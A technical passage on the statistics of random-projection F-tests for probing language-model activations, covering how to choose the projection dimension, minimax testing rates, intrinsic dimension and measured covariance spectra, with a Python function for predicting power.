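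With 100 prompts instead of 400, a test on the same 20 mixtures needs more than four times the signal to reach the same power. The weak layer-0 score in Jalal-Kamali's study corresponds to $s$ of about 0.11 on 100 prompts. The test would have less than 80% power to detect this signal, even with $k=5$ and no signal lost in the projection.

### When every direction has the same variance

If the activations vary equally in all $p = 4{,}096$ directions, a random projection to $k$ dimensions keeps on average $k/p$ of the signal, or 4.9% for $k = 200$.

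The most favourable label possible is a numerical score that is an exact linear function of the activations, with no noise. Even then, the projection keeps only 4.9% of the score's variance and turns the other 95.1% into noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from infinity to $0.049/0.951 \approx 0.051$. With 400 prompts, the test's power is about 18%. Reaching 80% would take more than 900 prompts, even with the best $k$ for that sample size.

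This can also happen when the variances aren't exactly equal. Ouyang and colleagues prove that if all eigenvalues of the covariance matrix lie between two fixed positive bounds, the retained signal is of order $k/p$ for any difference between the class means, even one in a favourable direction.

This is also the setting that justifies the usual advice to take $k = n/2$. Write $k = yn$. If the retained signal is proportional to $k$, the signal term in the power formula is proportional to

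$$y\sqrt{\frac{1-y}{y}} = \sqrt{y(1-y)},$$

which is largest at $y = 1/2$. Lopes and colleagues derived the rule this way. The maximum is fairly flat: with 400 prompts, $k = 80$ gives a signal term 80% as large as $k = 200$ does, though $k = 20$ gives only 44%.

They also compared five values of $k/n$ from 0.1 to 0.9 by simulation, with 50 observations per group and 200 variables. Setting $k$ to half the sample size worked best when all variances were equal, as the formula predicts. It was also close to the best of the five when the eigenvalues fell off quickly, but that result depends on how the simulation placed the signal, so it may not hold in general.

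### A decaying spectrum helps only if the signal follows it

When a few directions hold most of the variance, the mixtures consist mainly of those directions. A projection then loses much less of the signal only if the signal also lies in those directions.

Li and colleagues compare tests on average under their Assumption A, that the vector $\Sigma^{1/2}\beta$ is equally likely to point in any direction. This vector is the *whitened* signal, the signal after rescaling the principal directions of the activations to variance one. Under this assumption, the expected share is $k/p$ for every spectrum.

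The proof is short. Let $u$ be the whitened signal scaled to length one, and let

$$P = \Sigma^{1/2}S\,(S^\top\Sigma S)^{-1}S^\top\Sigma^{1/2},$$

so that the retained share is $u^\top P u$. Since $\operatorname{tr}(AB) = \operatorname{tr}(BA)$, the trace of $P$ equals the trace of $(S^\top\Sigma S)^{-1}(S^\top\Sigma S)$, which is the $k \times k$ identity matrix, so $\operatorname{tr}(P) = k$. A random direction of length one has $E[uu^\top] = I/p$. Therefore

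$$E[u^\top P u] = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(P\,E[uu^\top]\right) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(P)}{p} = \frac{k}{p}.$$

This average does not depend on the covariance matrix. The share also varies little around it. With $k=200$ and $p=4{,}096$, the share falls between about 4.0% and 5.8% in 95% of cases.

Assumption A is a strong claim about the label. It implies that each of the 4,096 principal directions explains the same amount of the label on average, however little the activations vary along it. If direction 4,000 has 1/4,000 of the variance of direction 1, its regression weight must be about 63 times as large to explain as much of the label.

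There are other ways to state the assumption that no direction is special, and they lead to very different results. Lopes and colleagues assume that the raw difference between the class means is equally likely to point anywhere. A direction with variance $\lambda_j$ then contributes in proportion to $1/\lambda_j$, so most of the signal lies where the activations vary least, and a random projection keeps less than $k/p$ of it. They placed the signal this way in their simulation with a decaying spectrum, so it couldn't have shown the advantage of a small $k$ when the signal lies mostly in high-variance directions. If instead the regression weights on the principal directions are all similar in size, each direction contributes in proportion to $\lambda_j$, and the projection keeps more than $k/p$ of the signal.

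How much more depends on the share $\eta_j$ that the projection keeps of a signal lying along direction $j$. Slawski (2017), in *On Principal Components Regression, Random Projections, and Column Subsampling*, shows that the expected shares depend only on the spectrum and add up to $k$. A projection therefore has a fixed budget of $k$ to divide among $p$ directions. Slawski leaves open how the spectrum determines the division, but when $k$ is reasonably large there is a good approximation:

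$$\eta_j \approx \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\kappa}, \qquad\text{with } \kappa \text{ chosen so that } \sum_{j=1}^p \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\kappa} = k.$$

The formula approximates the exact share, $\lambda_j q_j/(1+\lambda_j q_j)$, where $q_j = s_j^\top A_{-j}^{-1}s_j$. Here $s_j$ contains the $k$ random weights on direction $j$, and $A_{-j}$ is the matrix $S^\top\Sigma S$ without that direction's contribution. Since $s_j$ is independent of $A_{-j}$, $q_j$ stays close to the trace of $A_{-j}^{-1}$, which is nearly the same for every $j$. Replacing $q_j$ with this common value, written $1/\kappa$, gives the formula.

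The table uses an example spectrum whose $j$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/j$. It compares the shares retained under Assumption A and under equal weights. The last column is the power under equal weights for 400 prompts and a signal that starts at $s = 0.25$.

| $k$ | Share kept, Assumption A | Share kept, equal weights | Power, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.9% | 49% | 40% |
| 80 | 2.0% | 37% | 61% |
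| 40 | 1.0% | 28% | 66% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 20% | 64% |

Under equal weights, $k=200$, half the sample size, is a poor choice. It keeps the most signal of the four values, but less than twice as much as $k=40$, while the signal required is roughly three times as large. Under Assumption A, $k=200$ is the best of the four, but its power is only about 7%, so the choice hardly matters.

### Rules for choosing k

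Li and colleagues recommend $k = n/2$ when nothing is known about the covariance spectrum. They derive this from a bound on the efficiency of an older test relative to theirs. The bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho = k/n$, so it is smallest, and most favourable to their test, at $\rho = 1/2$ (they write "maximized", evidently a slip). The bound relies on Assumption A, so the rule best suits a setting where, if $p$ is ten times $n$, the test has little power anyway.

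*RAPTT* (Srivastava, Li and Ruppert, 2014) chooses the $k$ whose F-distribution has the smallest critical value, which depends only on the sample size. This gives $k=43$ for two groups of 50 and $k=62$ for two groups of 70. The same calculation gives about 186 for two groups of 200, so in practice the method keeps slightly fewer projections than the half-sample rule. The reasoning is loose, because a lower critical value doesn't mean higher power when $k$ also changes. With 400 prompts, the critical value is 1.60 for $k=20$ and 1.26 for $k=200$, yet $k=20$ needs only about a quarter of the signal to reach the same power.

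In their simulations, the rule nearly always achieved at least 85% of the power of the best $k$. But of the four covariance matrices they tried, one was the identity and none had a steep spectrum across its whole range. With other spectra the loss can be larger, as in the $1/j$ example, where $k = 200$ achieves about 60% of the best power under equal weights.

When the data have a low intrinsic dimension $r$, roughly the number of leading directions that hold nearly all the variance and signal, Li and colleagues recommend a $k$ that is proportional to $r$ and larger than it. In the limit, such a projection keeps the whole signal, so increasing $k$ further only dilutes it. This advice is hard to apply because $r$ depends on where the signal is, which the researcher doesn't know, and the theory doesn't specify the constant of proportionality. In one simulation, with 50 observations and 500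 variables, they used $k = \lfloor 2\log p\rfloor = 12$ for eigenvalues that fall roughly like $i^{-2/3}$. That is slower than the decay required in their worked examples of low-dimensional spectra, so the 12 looks like a judgement call. The test missed the signal in at most 2.6% of runs, but the simulation was a favourable case because it drew the regression weights independently of the principal directions, which gives those directions equal weights on average.

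It is more practical to estimate the retained share from the activations. Slawski proposes a fast way to measure how much of $X$ a projection misses, which is to multiply $X$ by a few random vectors and see how badly the mixtures predict the products. Each product acts as a fake label that weights the coordinates randomly, and so equally on average. The function below uses this idea to predict power for a given $k$. It needs the imports from the earlier code.

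```
from scipy.stats import ncf

def predicted_power(X, k, s=0.25, draws=20, seed=1):
    n, p = X.shape
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    Xc = X - X.mean(axis=0)
    shares = []
    for _ in range(draws):
        fake = Xc @ rng.standard_normal(p)
        M = Xc @ rng.standard_normal((p, k))
        res = fake - M @ np.linalg.lstsq(M, fake, rcond=None)[0]
        r2 = 1 - np.sum(res ** 2) / np.sum(fake ** 2)
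        shares.append(1 - (1 - r2) * (n - 1) / (n - k - 1))
    a = np.mean(shares)
    after = a * s / (1 + (1 - a) * s)
    crit = f.isf(0.05, k, n - k - 1)
    return ncf.sf(crit, k, n - k - 1, (n - 1) * after)
```

The adjustment to `r2` matters because 200 columns explain about half the variance of even an unrelated variable in a sample of 400. The researcher runs the function for a handful of values of $k$, with $s$ set to the weakest signal worth detecting, and picks the value with the highest predicted power. The prediction relies on the equal-weights assumption, so the test will have less power than predicted if the label depends on low-variance directions, but a wrong prediction can't raise the false-positive rate.

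The exact level holds for any fixed set of activations, and fixing the activations also fixes a $k$ computed from them.

Running the test with $k = 20$, 80 and 200 and reporting the smallest p-value makes the choice of $k$ depend on the labels. The false-positive rate is then between 5% and 15%, depending on how strongly the three tests agree. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by three would keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, but would make the test less likely to detect a real signal.

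### Random mixtures or principal components

A researcher who hopes the signal lies in high-variance directions could run the F-test on the top $k$ principal components, which is as valid as using random mixtures. Castelli (2026) points out in *Estimation of projection operators with Gaussian noise* that principal components regression chooses its subspace from $X$ alone, whereas partial least squares looks for the components most correlated with the response. With partial least squares, the F-test would therefore not keep its significance level unless the researcher found the components on separate prompts.

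The top $k$ principal components keep all of the signal along their own directions and none along the others, while $k$ random mixtures keep some of the signal along every direction. With the $1/j$ spectrum and $k = 80$, the random mixtures keep about 93% of a signal along direction 1, 59% along direction 10, 15% along direction 80 and 4% along direction 300.

If the weights are equal, principal components do much better than random mixtures. With the same spectrum, the top 20 components capture 40% of the signal, compared with 20% for 20 random mixtures, and using them raises the power for $s=0.25$ from 64% to about 97%. This calculation treats the principal directions as known, but a researcher with 400 prompts has to estimate them, so the real power will differ somewhat.

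A larger $k$ narrows the gap in prediction error between random mixtures and principal components. Slawski cites a result by Halko and colleagues that $2r+1$ random mixtures miss, on average, at most twice as much of the variance in $X$ as the top $r$ principal components. In his own simulation, with 1,000 observations, 500 variables and eigenvalues proportional to $1/j^2$, the best number to keep was 40 for principal components and about 80 for random mixtures. At the lower noise level, their prediction errors were roughly 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.125 for ordinary least squares. He knows of no setting in which random projection predicts substantially better than principal components.

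For a test, random mixtures do better than principal components when the signal lies entirely beyond the top $k$ principal directions. With principal components, the test's power is then no higher than its 5% false-positive rate, whereas random mixtures keep a little of the signal. Even so, their power is only about 20% for a signal of $s = 0.25$ along direction 81, with $k = 80$ and the $1/j$ spectrum. Under Assumption A, both methods keep the same share of the signal on average, $k/p$, because the proof requires only that $P$ projects onto $k$ directions chosen without the labels. So no other label-free choice of $k$ directions could beat $k/p$ under that assumption.

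In a probing study, the main reason to use random projection is to guard against missing a signal outside the top principal components. The usual argument, that it saves compute, matters little here because computing the principal components of 400 activation vectors is quick. To cover both the top components and the remaining variation, a researcher can put, say, 20 principal components and 20 random mixtures of the remaining variation into one regression, and the F-test on all 40 columns keeps its exact level.

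Keeping $k$ of the original coordinates at random takes even less computation, but is riskier. Slawski shows that it does as well on average as random mixing when the entries of $X$ are independent normal variables. When he built $X$ from heavy-tailed Cauchy entries instead, keeping random coordinates did considerably worse, while random mixing was unaffected.

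## What the minimax guarantee and the adaptive rates say

Li and colleagues advise matching $k$ to the intrinsic dimension $r$, based on two theorems. Theorem 2 shows that when $k$ is somewhat larger than $r$, the projected F-test detects signals about as weak as any test can. Theorem 3 gives a formula for the test's power that does not contain the random matrix. Both theorems hold in the limit of large $n$ and $p$ and require the activations and the label to belong to a class written $\mathcal{D}(r)$.

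### Minimax testing

No test is best against every signal. For example, an F-test on coordinate 7 alone is hard to beat when the signal is in coordinate 7, but useless when it is elsewhere. Minimax theory compares tests by their worst-case miss rate, which is how often a test misses the alternative it handles worst, among those in a chosen class whose signal has at least a given size. The minimax test is the one with the lowest worst-case miss rate.

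Some test can reliably detect every signal in the class if all of them are strong enough. The *minimax radius* is the smallest signal size, up to a constant factor, that makes this possible. If the class includes much weaker signals, every test has a high worst-case error rate.

Li and colleagues define the radius by requiring that, below it, the minimax miss rate can be pushed arbitrarily close to 1. This is impossible at a level of 5%, because a test that ignores the labels and rejects at random 5% of the time misses every signal 95% of the time, so the minimax miss rate can never exceed 95%. *Minimax adaptive tests for the Functional Linear model* (Hilgert, Mas and Verzelen, 2012) avoids the problem by fixing a level and a tolerated miss rate that add up to less than 1. *Minimax rate of testing in sparse linear regression* (Carpentier, Collier and colleagues, 2018) adds the false-positive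 rate to the worst miss rate. That sum is exactly 1 for a test that ignores the data, so a signal is undetectable when no test can get the sum much below 1. The proof by Li and colleagues bounds this sum, so their theorem holds once the definition is corrected.

### The class D(r)

Let $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_p$ be the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, and let $\tilde\beta_i$ be the regression weight on the $i$-th principal direction. The problem has intrinsic dimension up to $r$ if, for some $\eta$ that tends to zero as $p$ grows,

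$$\Big(\frac1r\sum_{i\le r}\tilde\beta_i^2\Big)\sum_{i>r}\lambda_i+\sum_{i>r}\tilde\beta_i^2\lambda_i\;\le\;\eta\,\beta^\top\Sigma\beta,$$

$$\Big(\frac1r\sum_{i\le r}\tilde\beta_i^2+\frac1{p-r}\sum_{i>r}\tilde\beta_i^2\Big)\,r\lambda_{r+1}\;\le\;\eta\,\beta^\top\Sigma\beta.$$

The right-hand side is a small fraction $\eta$ of the explained variance. In the first inequality, the first term is the total variance of the activations beyond the first $r$ directions, multiplied by the average squared weight on those $r$ directions. It has to be small because random mixtures pick up the leftover variance along with the signal. The second term is the signal beyond the first $r$ directions, which must be negligible. The second inequality rules out a single leftover direction with a large variance.

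The optimality theorem in the conference submission by Li and colleagues assumes that the activations and the noise are normally distributed and independent of each other.

### Why no test can beat the radius

Theorem 2 gives the squared radius over $\mathcal{D}(r)$ as

$$\epsilon_n^2 = \frac{\sqrt r}{n},$$

on the scale of the signal strength $s$. The projected F-test reaches it with any $k$ between $ar$ and $br$, for constants $b \ge a > 1$. Doubling the number of prompts halves the smallest detectable signal, and quadrupling the intrinsic dimension doubles it. The number of coordinates $p$ matters only through $r$.

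The lower bound comes from one hard case in the class, where the activations vary equally in $r$ directions and not at all in the others. Both inequalities hold in this case because every leftover eigenvalue is zero. Each of the $r$ directions gets a weight of $+\tau/\sqrt r$ or $-\tau/\sqrt r$, with the sign chosen by a coin toss, so the signal strength is $\tau^2$ when $\sigma = 1$. A test that does well in the worst case must also do well on average over the coin tosses, so it must be able to distinguish data with no signal from this random mixture of alternatives.

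How well any test can do that depends on the chi-square divergence $\chi^2$ between the two distributions. The two error rates always add up to at least $1-\sqrt{\chi^2}$. For normal noise,

$$1+\chi^2 = E\exp\big(\langle X\beta, X\beta'\rangle\big),$$

where $\beta$ and $\beta'$ are two independent draws of the weights. The inner product is close to $n\langle\beta,\beta'\rangle$, which is $n\tau^2/r$ times a sum of $r$ random signs. Therefore

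$$1+\chi^2\approx\cosh\!\left(\frac{n\tau^2}{r}\right)^{r}\le\exp\!\left(\frac{n^2\tau^4}{2r}\right).$$

Setting $\tau^2 = c\sqrt r/n$ makes the right-hand side $e^{c^2/2}$. For small $c$ the divergence is close to zero, so the error rates of any test add up to nearly 1. Carpentier and colleagues use a slightly different mixture, with equal positive weights on a random subset of the directions. Li and colleagues reuse that argument and take the bound on the divergence from *Minimax estimation of linear and quadratic functionals on sparsity classes* (2015).

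Replacing the inner product by $n\langle\beta,\beta'\rangle$ is harmless only while $\tau^2$ is small compared with $1/\sqrt n$. When $r$ exceeds $n$, $\sqrt r/n$ is larger than $1/\sqrt n$, and the lower bound of Carpentier and colleagues stays at order $1/\sqrt n$. It stops growing because anyone who knows the noise variance can detect signals of that order, in any number of dimensions, by checking whether the labels vary more than the noise would explain. This check doesn't help in a probing study, because the noise variance is unknown and a balanced yes/no label has variance 0.25 whether or not the activations predict it.

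For $r < n$, the radius is the same as for an ordinary regression on $r$ uncorrelated variables of equal variance. *Invariance-based Inference in High-Dimensional Regression with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Guo and Toulis, 2023) gives a test that reaches that rate, with $p$ in place of $r$, by randomly flipping the signs of the labels.

### Why the projected F-test reaches it

The other half of the theorem rests on Lemma 1. If the problem is in $\mathcal{D}(r)$ and $k$ lies between $ar$ and $br$ with $a > 1$, then

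$$\frac{\Delta_k^2}{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}\to 1\quad\text{in probability.}$$

In the limit, the projection keeps all of the signal.

The proof uses the fact that the lost signal is the smallest prediction error from approximating $\beta$ with a combination $S\xi$ of the random columns, so any particular $\xi$ gives an upper bound on the loss. When $k \ge r$, some $\xi$ makes $S\xi$ match $\beta$ exactly on the $r$ leading directions, so only the remaining directions contribute to the error. Li and colleagues find the best such $\xi$ with a Lagrange multiplier and show that its error is at most a constant times the first term of the first inequality plus a constant times the second. Both terms are small by the definition of $\mathcal{D}(r)$.

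The requirement $a > 1$ comes from the matching step. The part of $S$ that acts on the leading directions is a random $r \times k$ matrix. If $k = r$, that matrix is usually close to singular, so matching $\beta$ can require very large weights $\xi$, which bring in a lot of leftover variance. If $k$ exceeds $r$ by a fixed proportion, the matrix is well conditioned with overwhelming probability.

The rest of the proof is Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that a random variable falls a distance $d$ below its mean by its variance divided by $d^2$. Write $\theta = n\Delta_k^2/\nu^2$ for the average non-centrality. The mean of $F$ exceeds the critical value by about $\theta/k$, and the variance of $F$ is at most a constant times

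$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[\frac{(k+\theta)^2}{n}+k+\theta\right].$$

The miss rate is then at most a constant times $(k+\theta)/\theta^2 + (k+\theta)^2/(n\theta^2)$, which tends to zero once $\theta$ is much larger than $\sqrt k$. By Lemma 1, $\theta$ is roughly $ns$, and $k$ is proportional to $r$, so the condition is that $s$ is much larger than $\sqrt r/n$.

The appendix has three misprints. The proof of Theorem 2 restates Lemma 1 with a limit of 0 instead of 1, the bound on the chi-square divergence should tend to 0, not 1, and the inequality sign is reversed in the event whose probability is bounded using Chebyshev's inequality.

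### A power formula without the random matrix

Theorem 1 expresses power through $\Delta_k^2$, which depends on the draw of $S$. Theorem 3 uses Lemma 1 to replace it with the full signal. For problems in $\mathcal{D}(r)$ with $k$ proportional to $r$, and a signal that is small compared with $k/n$,

$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(-z_\alpha+\frac{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}{\sigma^2}\sqrt{\frac{n(n-k)}{2k}}\right).$$

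Every term in this expression is fixed, so two researchers who draw different matrices should have nearly the same power. Like Theorem 1, the expression also holds without normality under milder conditions.

The formula is optimistic at the sizes that probing studies use. With 400 prompts, 4,096 coordinates, eigenvalues proportional to $j^{-1.5}$, and equal weights on all principal directions, the intrinsic dimension is about 34, as calculated below, and $k = 68$ is twice that. For a signal of $s = 0.1$, Theorem 3 gives a power of 93%. The non-central F-distribution gives 81% if the projection keeps all of the signal. But the approximation used earlier to choose $k$ puts the retained share at 84%, which lowers the power to about 70%.

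### Rates for particular spectra

Li and colleagues work out $r$ for four examples, all with $\eta = 1/\log p$. The first three assume that the weights on the principal directions are similar in size.

| Structure | $r$ is at most of order | Squared radius |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_j \propto j^{-\alpha}$, $\alpha>1$ | $(\log p)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ | $(\log p)^{1/(2\alpha-2)}/n$ |
| $\lambda_j \propto \exp(-j^{\gamma})$, $\gamma>0$ | $(\log\log p)^{1/\gamma}$ | $(\log\log p)^{1/(2\gamma)}/n$ |
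| $m$ blocks of highly correlated coordinates | $m$ | $\sqrt m/n$ |
| $\lambda_j \propto 1/j$, with $\tilde\beta_j^2$ of order $1/j$ | $(\log p)^3$ | $(\log p)^{3/2}/n$ |

In the first two rows and the last, $r$ grows far more slowly than $p$. Li and colleagues remark that these dimensions are much smaller than the effective dimensions found for estimation problems with the same spectra, which fits the common belief that testing is easier than estimating. The choice of $\eta$ also helps keep $r$ small. With 4,096 coordinates, $1/\log p$ is 0.12, so the $r$ leading directions need to hold only 88% of the variance.

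The third row requires a correlation $\rho$ within each block of at least $1 - c/\log p$, which is close to 1. Suppose 4,096 coordinates of unit variance form 64 blocks of 64, with $\rho = 0.9$. Each block has one direction with variance 57.7 and 63 directions with variance 0.1. The 64 large directions hold 90% of the variance, and $r = 64$. The first 63 hold enough of the variance, but $r = 63$ fails the second inequality because it leaves out the 64th direction, which has a large variance.

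With $\rho = 0.8$, the 64 large directions hold only 80% of the variance. The other directions are all equally small, so $r$ has to rise to 1,634 before the first $r$ directions hold 88%. The test's performance changes much less than $r$ does. With equal weights, 128 random mixtures keep about 82% of the signal in the first case and 67% in this one. The number $r$ depends on whether the spectrum passes a threshold, so a large $r$ does not necessarily mean the projection loses most of the signal.

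### The intrinsic dimension at 4,096 coordinates

The orders in the table ignore constants, which matter a great deal at realistic sizes. For $\alpha = 1.25$ and $p = 4{,}096$, $(\log p)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ is about 4,787, which is more than the number of coordinates, so it is better to compute $r$ from the definition.

With equal weights, Li and colleagues simplify the two inequalities to

$$\sum_{i>r}\lambda_i\le\eta\sum_{i=1}^p\lambda_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad r\lambda_{r+1}\le\eta\sum_{i=1}^p\lambda_i.$$

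This drops a factor of 2 from the left-hand sides. The factor does not affect the rates, but it changes the numbers considerably. The table gives the smallest $r$ with and without the factor, using $\eta = 1/\log p$.

| Eigenvalues | $r$, simplified conditions | $r$, full inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| $j^{-2}$ | 5 | 10 |
| $j^{-1.5}$ | 34 | 115 |
| $j^{-1.25}$ | 264 | 826 |
| $j^{-1}$ | 1,406 | none below 4,096 |

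With 400 prompts, $k$ must be below 400 and above $r$. Such a $k$ is easy to find for the spectra $j^{-2}$ and $j^{-1.5}$. For $j^{-1.25}$, it is just possible under the simplified conditions and impossible under the full ones. For $j^{-1}$, no such $k$ exists under either set of conditions, so Theorems 2 and 3 do not apply. More coordinates wouldn't help, because $r$ grows in proportion to $p$ with this spectrum and this $\eta$.

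The value of $\eta$ is also a convention. The definition concerns a sequence of ever larger problems in which $\eta$ tends to zero, and it doesn't determine its value for a single data set. Using 0.05 instead of 0.12 raises $r$ from 34 to 156 for $j^{-1.5}$.

If the label depends mostly on the high-variance directions, the intrinsic dimension can be far lower. In the fourth example in the table of rates, the eigenvalues and the squared weights both fall like $1/j$, and the full inequalities give $r = 103$. A projection to $k = 206$ would then keep about 94% of the signal. With equal weights, the same spectrum gives $r = 1{,}406$, and 200 mixtures keep only about half the signal. A researcher therefore can't tell from the activations alone whether the theorems apply.

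Choosing $k > r$ can be a poor choice even when it is available. With eigenvalues proportional to $j^{-1.25}$, equal weights, 400 prompts and $s = 0.25$, a projection to $k = 265$ keeps about 79% of the signal and has about 50% power. A projection to $k = 60$ keeps only 62% of the signal but has about 97% power. Similarly, with $j^{-1.5}$ and $s = 0.1$, power is 70% at $k = 68$ and 90% at $k = 20$, which is well below $r = 34$.

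This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which covers the worst case in $\mathcal{D}(r)$ and ignores constant factors. Suppose the activations vary in exactly $r$ directions, with half of them having 10,000 times the variance of the other half. Then $r/2$ random mixtures consist almost entirely of the high-variance half and keep about 1% of a signal in the low-variance half, while $r$ mixtures keep all of it. Choosing $k$ above $r$ protects against such cases. A researcher who assumes roughly equal weights loses power by choosing $k$ this large, and should choose it by predicted power instead.

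### In what sense the test is adaptive

Statisticians usually call a test adaptive if it reaches the right radius for every $r$ in some range without knowing $r$. The rates of Li and colleagues are adaptive in a weaker sense. The radius shrinks when $r$ is small if the researcher has set $k$ to match, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to choose $k$ from the data.

Their simulations illustrate the gap. To check Lemma 1, they generated eigenvalues proportional to $j^{-2}$ and $j^{-4}$ and set $k$ to three times the theoretical order of $r$. For $j^{-2}$ and 5,000 coordinates, that is 25 projections, about five times the value of $r$ that the simplified conditions give, and the retained signal stayed close to the full signal. When they measured miss rates on the same spectra, they treated the covariance structure as unknown and used $k = n/2$, which is 362 projections for 5,000 coordinates.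 With $k = n/2$, the test needs a signal of order $1/\sqrt n$ however small $r$ is, so a low intrinsic dimension helps only by letting the projections keep the signal.

A fully adaptive procedure has to try several values of $k$ and pay for the extra attempts. Hilgert and colleagues constructed one for a related problem, in which the predictor is a whole curve, such as a temperature record, and the F-test uses its leading principal components. They run the test with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on components and reject if any of the F-statistics exceeds a stricter critical value. There are two ways to set that value:

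- Divide the 5% by the number of tests, the Bonferroni correction.
- Replace the labels with simulated normal noise many times, record the smallest p-value each time, and use the 5% quantile of these as the threshold for each test.

The second accounts for the overlap between the tests, so its level is exactly 5% when the noise is normal, and it has at least as much power as the first.

Doubling $k$ at each step keeps the number of tests small. For 400 prompts, Hilgert and colleagues advise stopping at 128, which makes eight tests. Under Bonferroni, each has a level of 0.625%, and by the normal approximation the signal needed for 80% power rises by about a third. In theory, testing several values of $k$ increases the squared radius by a factor of $\sqrt{\log\log n}$, which is 1.34 for $n = 400$. They also prove that no test can avoid this factor if it has to be near-optimal over a family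 of nested classes.

Both corrections carry over to random mixtures. We can draw a single matrix $S$ with 128 columns and run the F-test on its first 1, 2, 4, …, 128 columns. The earlier argument about the level holds $X$ and $S$ fixed, so it covers all eight tests jointly. For any $r$ up to 64, the grid contains a $k$ between $2r$ and $4r$, so Lemma 1 applies to one of the tests. Repeating the Chebyshev argument at the stricter level gives a squared radius of order $\sqrt{r\log\log n}/n$, as long as $r$ is larger than $\log\log n$. Li and colleagues do not take this step, which would make their result adaptive in the usual sense.

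In the optimality theory of Hilgert and colleagues, the best $k$ also depends on the sample size. They let the signal fade gradually along the principal directions instead of requiring it to stop at $r$. If the largest signal that their class allows in direction $j$ falls like $j^{-q}$, the best number of components is of order $n^{2/(1+2q)}$. This number grows with $n$ because the test can detect weaker signals in a larger sample, so it becomes worthwhile to keep directions that hold less signal. In $\mathcal{D}(r)$, by contrast, the recommended $k$ is the same for 400 prompts as for 40,000. However, their theorems for non-normal noise require $k$ to be at most $n^{1/4}/\log^4 n$, which is less than 1 for $n = 400$ and for any larger sample anyone could collect.

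Most other adaptive tests for regression adapt to sparsity, the number of coordinates with nonzero weights. *Minimax risks for sparse regressions* (2010) combines F-tests on all subsets of up to $n/2$ coordinates with a Bonferroni correction, an idea it credits to Baraud and colleagues. *Adaptive Test Procedure for High Dimensional Regression Coefficient* (2026) aims for good power whether a few coordinates have strong effects or many have weak ones. Neither helps in choosing $k$, because rotating the activations changes the sparsity of $\beta$ but not the intrinsic dimension. Lin and colleagues face a similar choice with nuisance variables, and describe selecting a projection that preserves the target as "the remaining challenge".

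### How much the guarantee promises

Minimax rates leave constants unspecified, and the gap between the two halves of Theorem 2 is wide at practical sizes. For $r = 34$ and $n = 400$, the random-sign calculation shows that no 5% test can have 80% power against every alternative when $s$ is below about 0.013. An F-test on the 34 directions, if they were known, would need $s$ of about 0.07. The projected F-test with $k = 68$ needs about 0.10 even if it loses no signal. All of these are "of order $\sqrt r/n$", which is 0.015 here. Some other test might therefore do several times better, although the theorem shows that no test can improve on the rate at which the required signal grows with $r$ and shrinks with $n$.

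The constants in the proof of Lemma 1 are far worse. For $k = 2r$, they give an upper bound on the lost share of at least 6,000 times $\eta$. With $\eta = 1/\log p$, that bound falls below 100% only when $\log p$ exceeds 6,000. The approximate shares put the actual loss far below that bound, at 14% to 16% for $j^{-2}$ and $j^{-1.5}$ with 4,096 coordinates. But the loss goes to zero very slowly. Halving $\eta$ from 0.12 to 0.06 requires increasing $p$ from 4,096 to about 17 million.

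The guarantee also measures a signal by the variance it explains, $\beta^\top\Sigma\beta$, a Mahalanobis length. Carpentier and colleagues use the Euclidean length of $\beta$, but their variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the two measures agree in their setting. With a steep spectrum they can differ greatly. A long weight vector along a direction in which the activations hardly vary explains almost no variance, and Theorem 2 does not guarantee that the test will detect it. Explained variance is the more sensible measure for a probing study because it determines how well a linear probe could do.

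## Checking whether activations have the structure the theory needs

Randomly projecting activations from 4,096 dimensions to 40 may keep 8% or 80% of a signal. The share depends on how quickly the variance of the activations falls across principal directions and which of those directions hold the signal. Several groups have measured the fall in variance since 2025. There is less evidence about which directions hold concepts, but researchers can use the activations from their own study to check how much this affects the share kept.

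### How steep the spectrum has to be

Suppose that the $j$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$ and that the label depends equally on all principal directions. The table shows what a few values of $\alpha$ mean for 4,096 coordinates. It includes the two summaries of a spectrum that papers report most often:

- The *participation ratio* is $(\sum\lambda_j)^2/\sum\lambda_j^2$.
- The *effective rank* is $\exp(-\sum p_j\ln p_j)$, where $p_j$ is direction $j$'s share of the variance.

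Both equal 4,096 if the spectrum is flat and 1 if a single direction holds all the variance. The power is for 400 prompts, $k = 40$ and a signal of $s = 0.25$.

| $\alpha$ | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Signal kept by 40 mixtures | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 316 | 1,630 | 8% | 17% |
| 1 | 48 | 431 | 28% | 66% |
| 1.25 | 13 | 81 | 57% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 21 | 79% | over 99% |

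As the exponent $\alpha$ rises from 0.75 to 1.25, the test goes from nearly useless to nearly certain to detect the signal. The optimality theorem has a stricter requirement, that the intrinsic dimension $r$ be below the number of prompts. With 400 prompts, $\alpha$ must be above about 1.2 under the simplified conditions and about 1.35 under the full inequalities.

### Exponents measured in trained networks

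Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, fitted power laws to activation covariances at different layers of GPT-3-like models, the largest with a little under 3 billion parameters. The exponent rose with depth and fell during training, and was often below 1 afterwards. They also mention measured exponents of 1.2 to 1.3, which are consistent with the optimiser setting that worked best for them. Those values are at the edge of the range the theorem needs, and values below 1 are well outside it. They don't state in the appendix how many tokens they used for each covariance matrix or which ranks the fits covered.

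In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) pooled all token positions from a fixed set of held-out web text and fitted the exponent at the final layer. They fitted it over ranks 100–200 for 12-layer models, 200–400 for 36-layer models and 400–800 for 48-layer models. The early-training exponents they plot lie between roughly 0.6 and 1. They also found that models trained with different batch sizes had different spectra at the same loss, so a researcher can't infer a model's spectrum from its loss.

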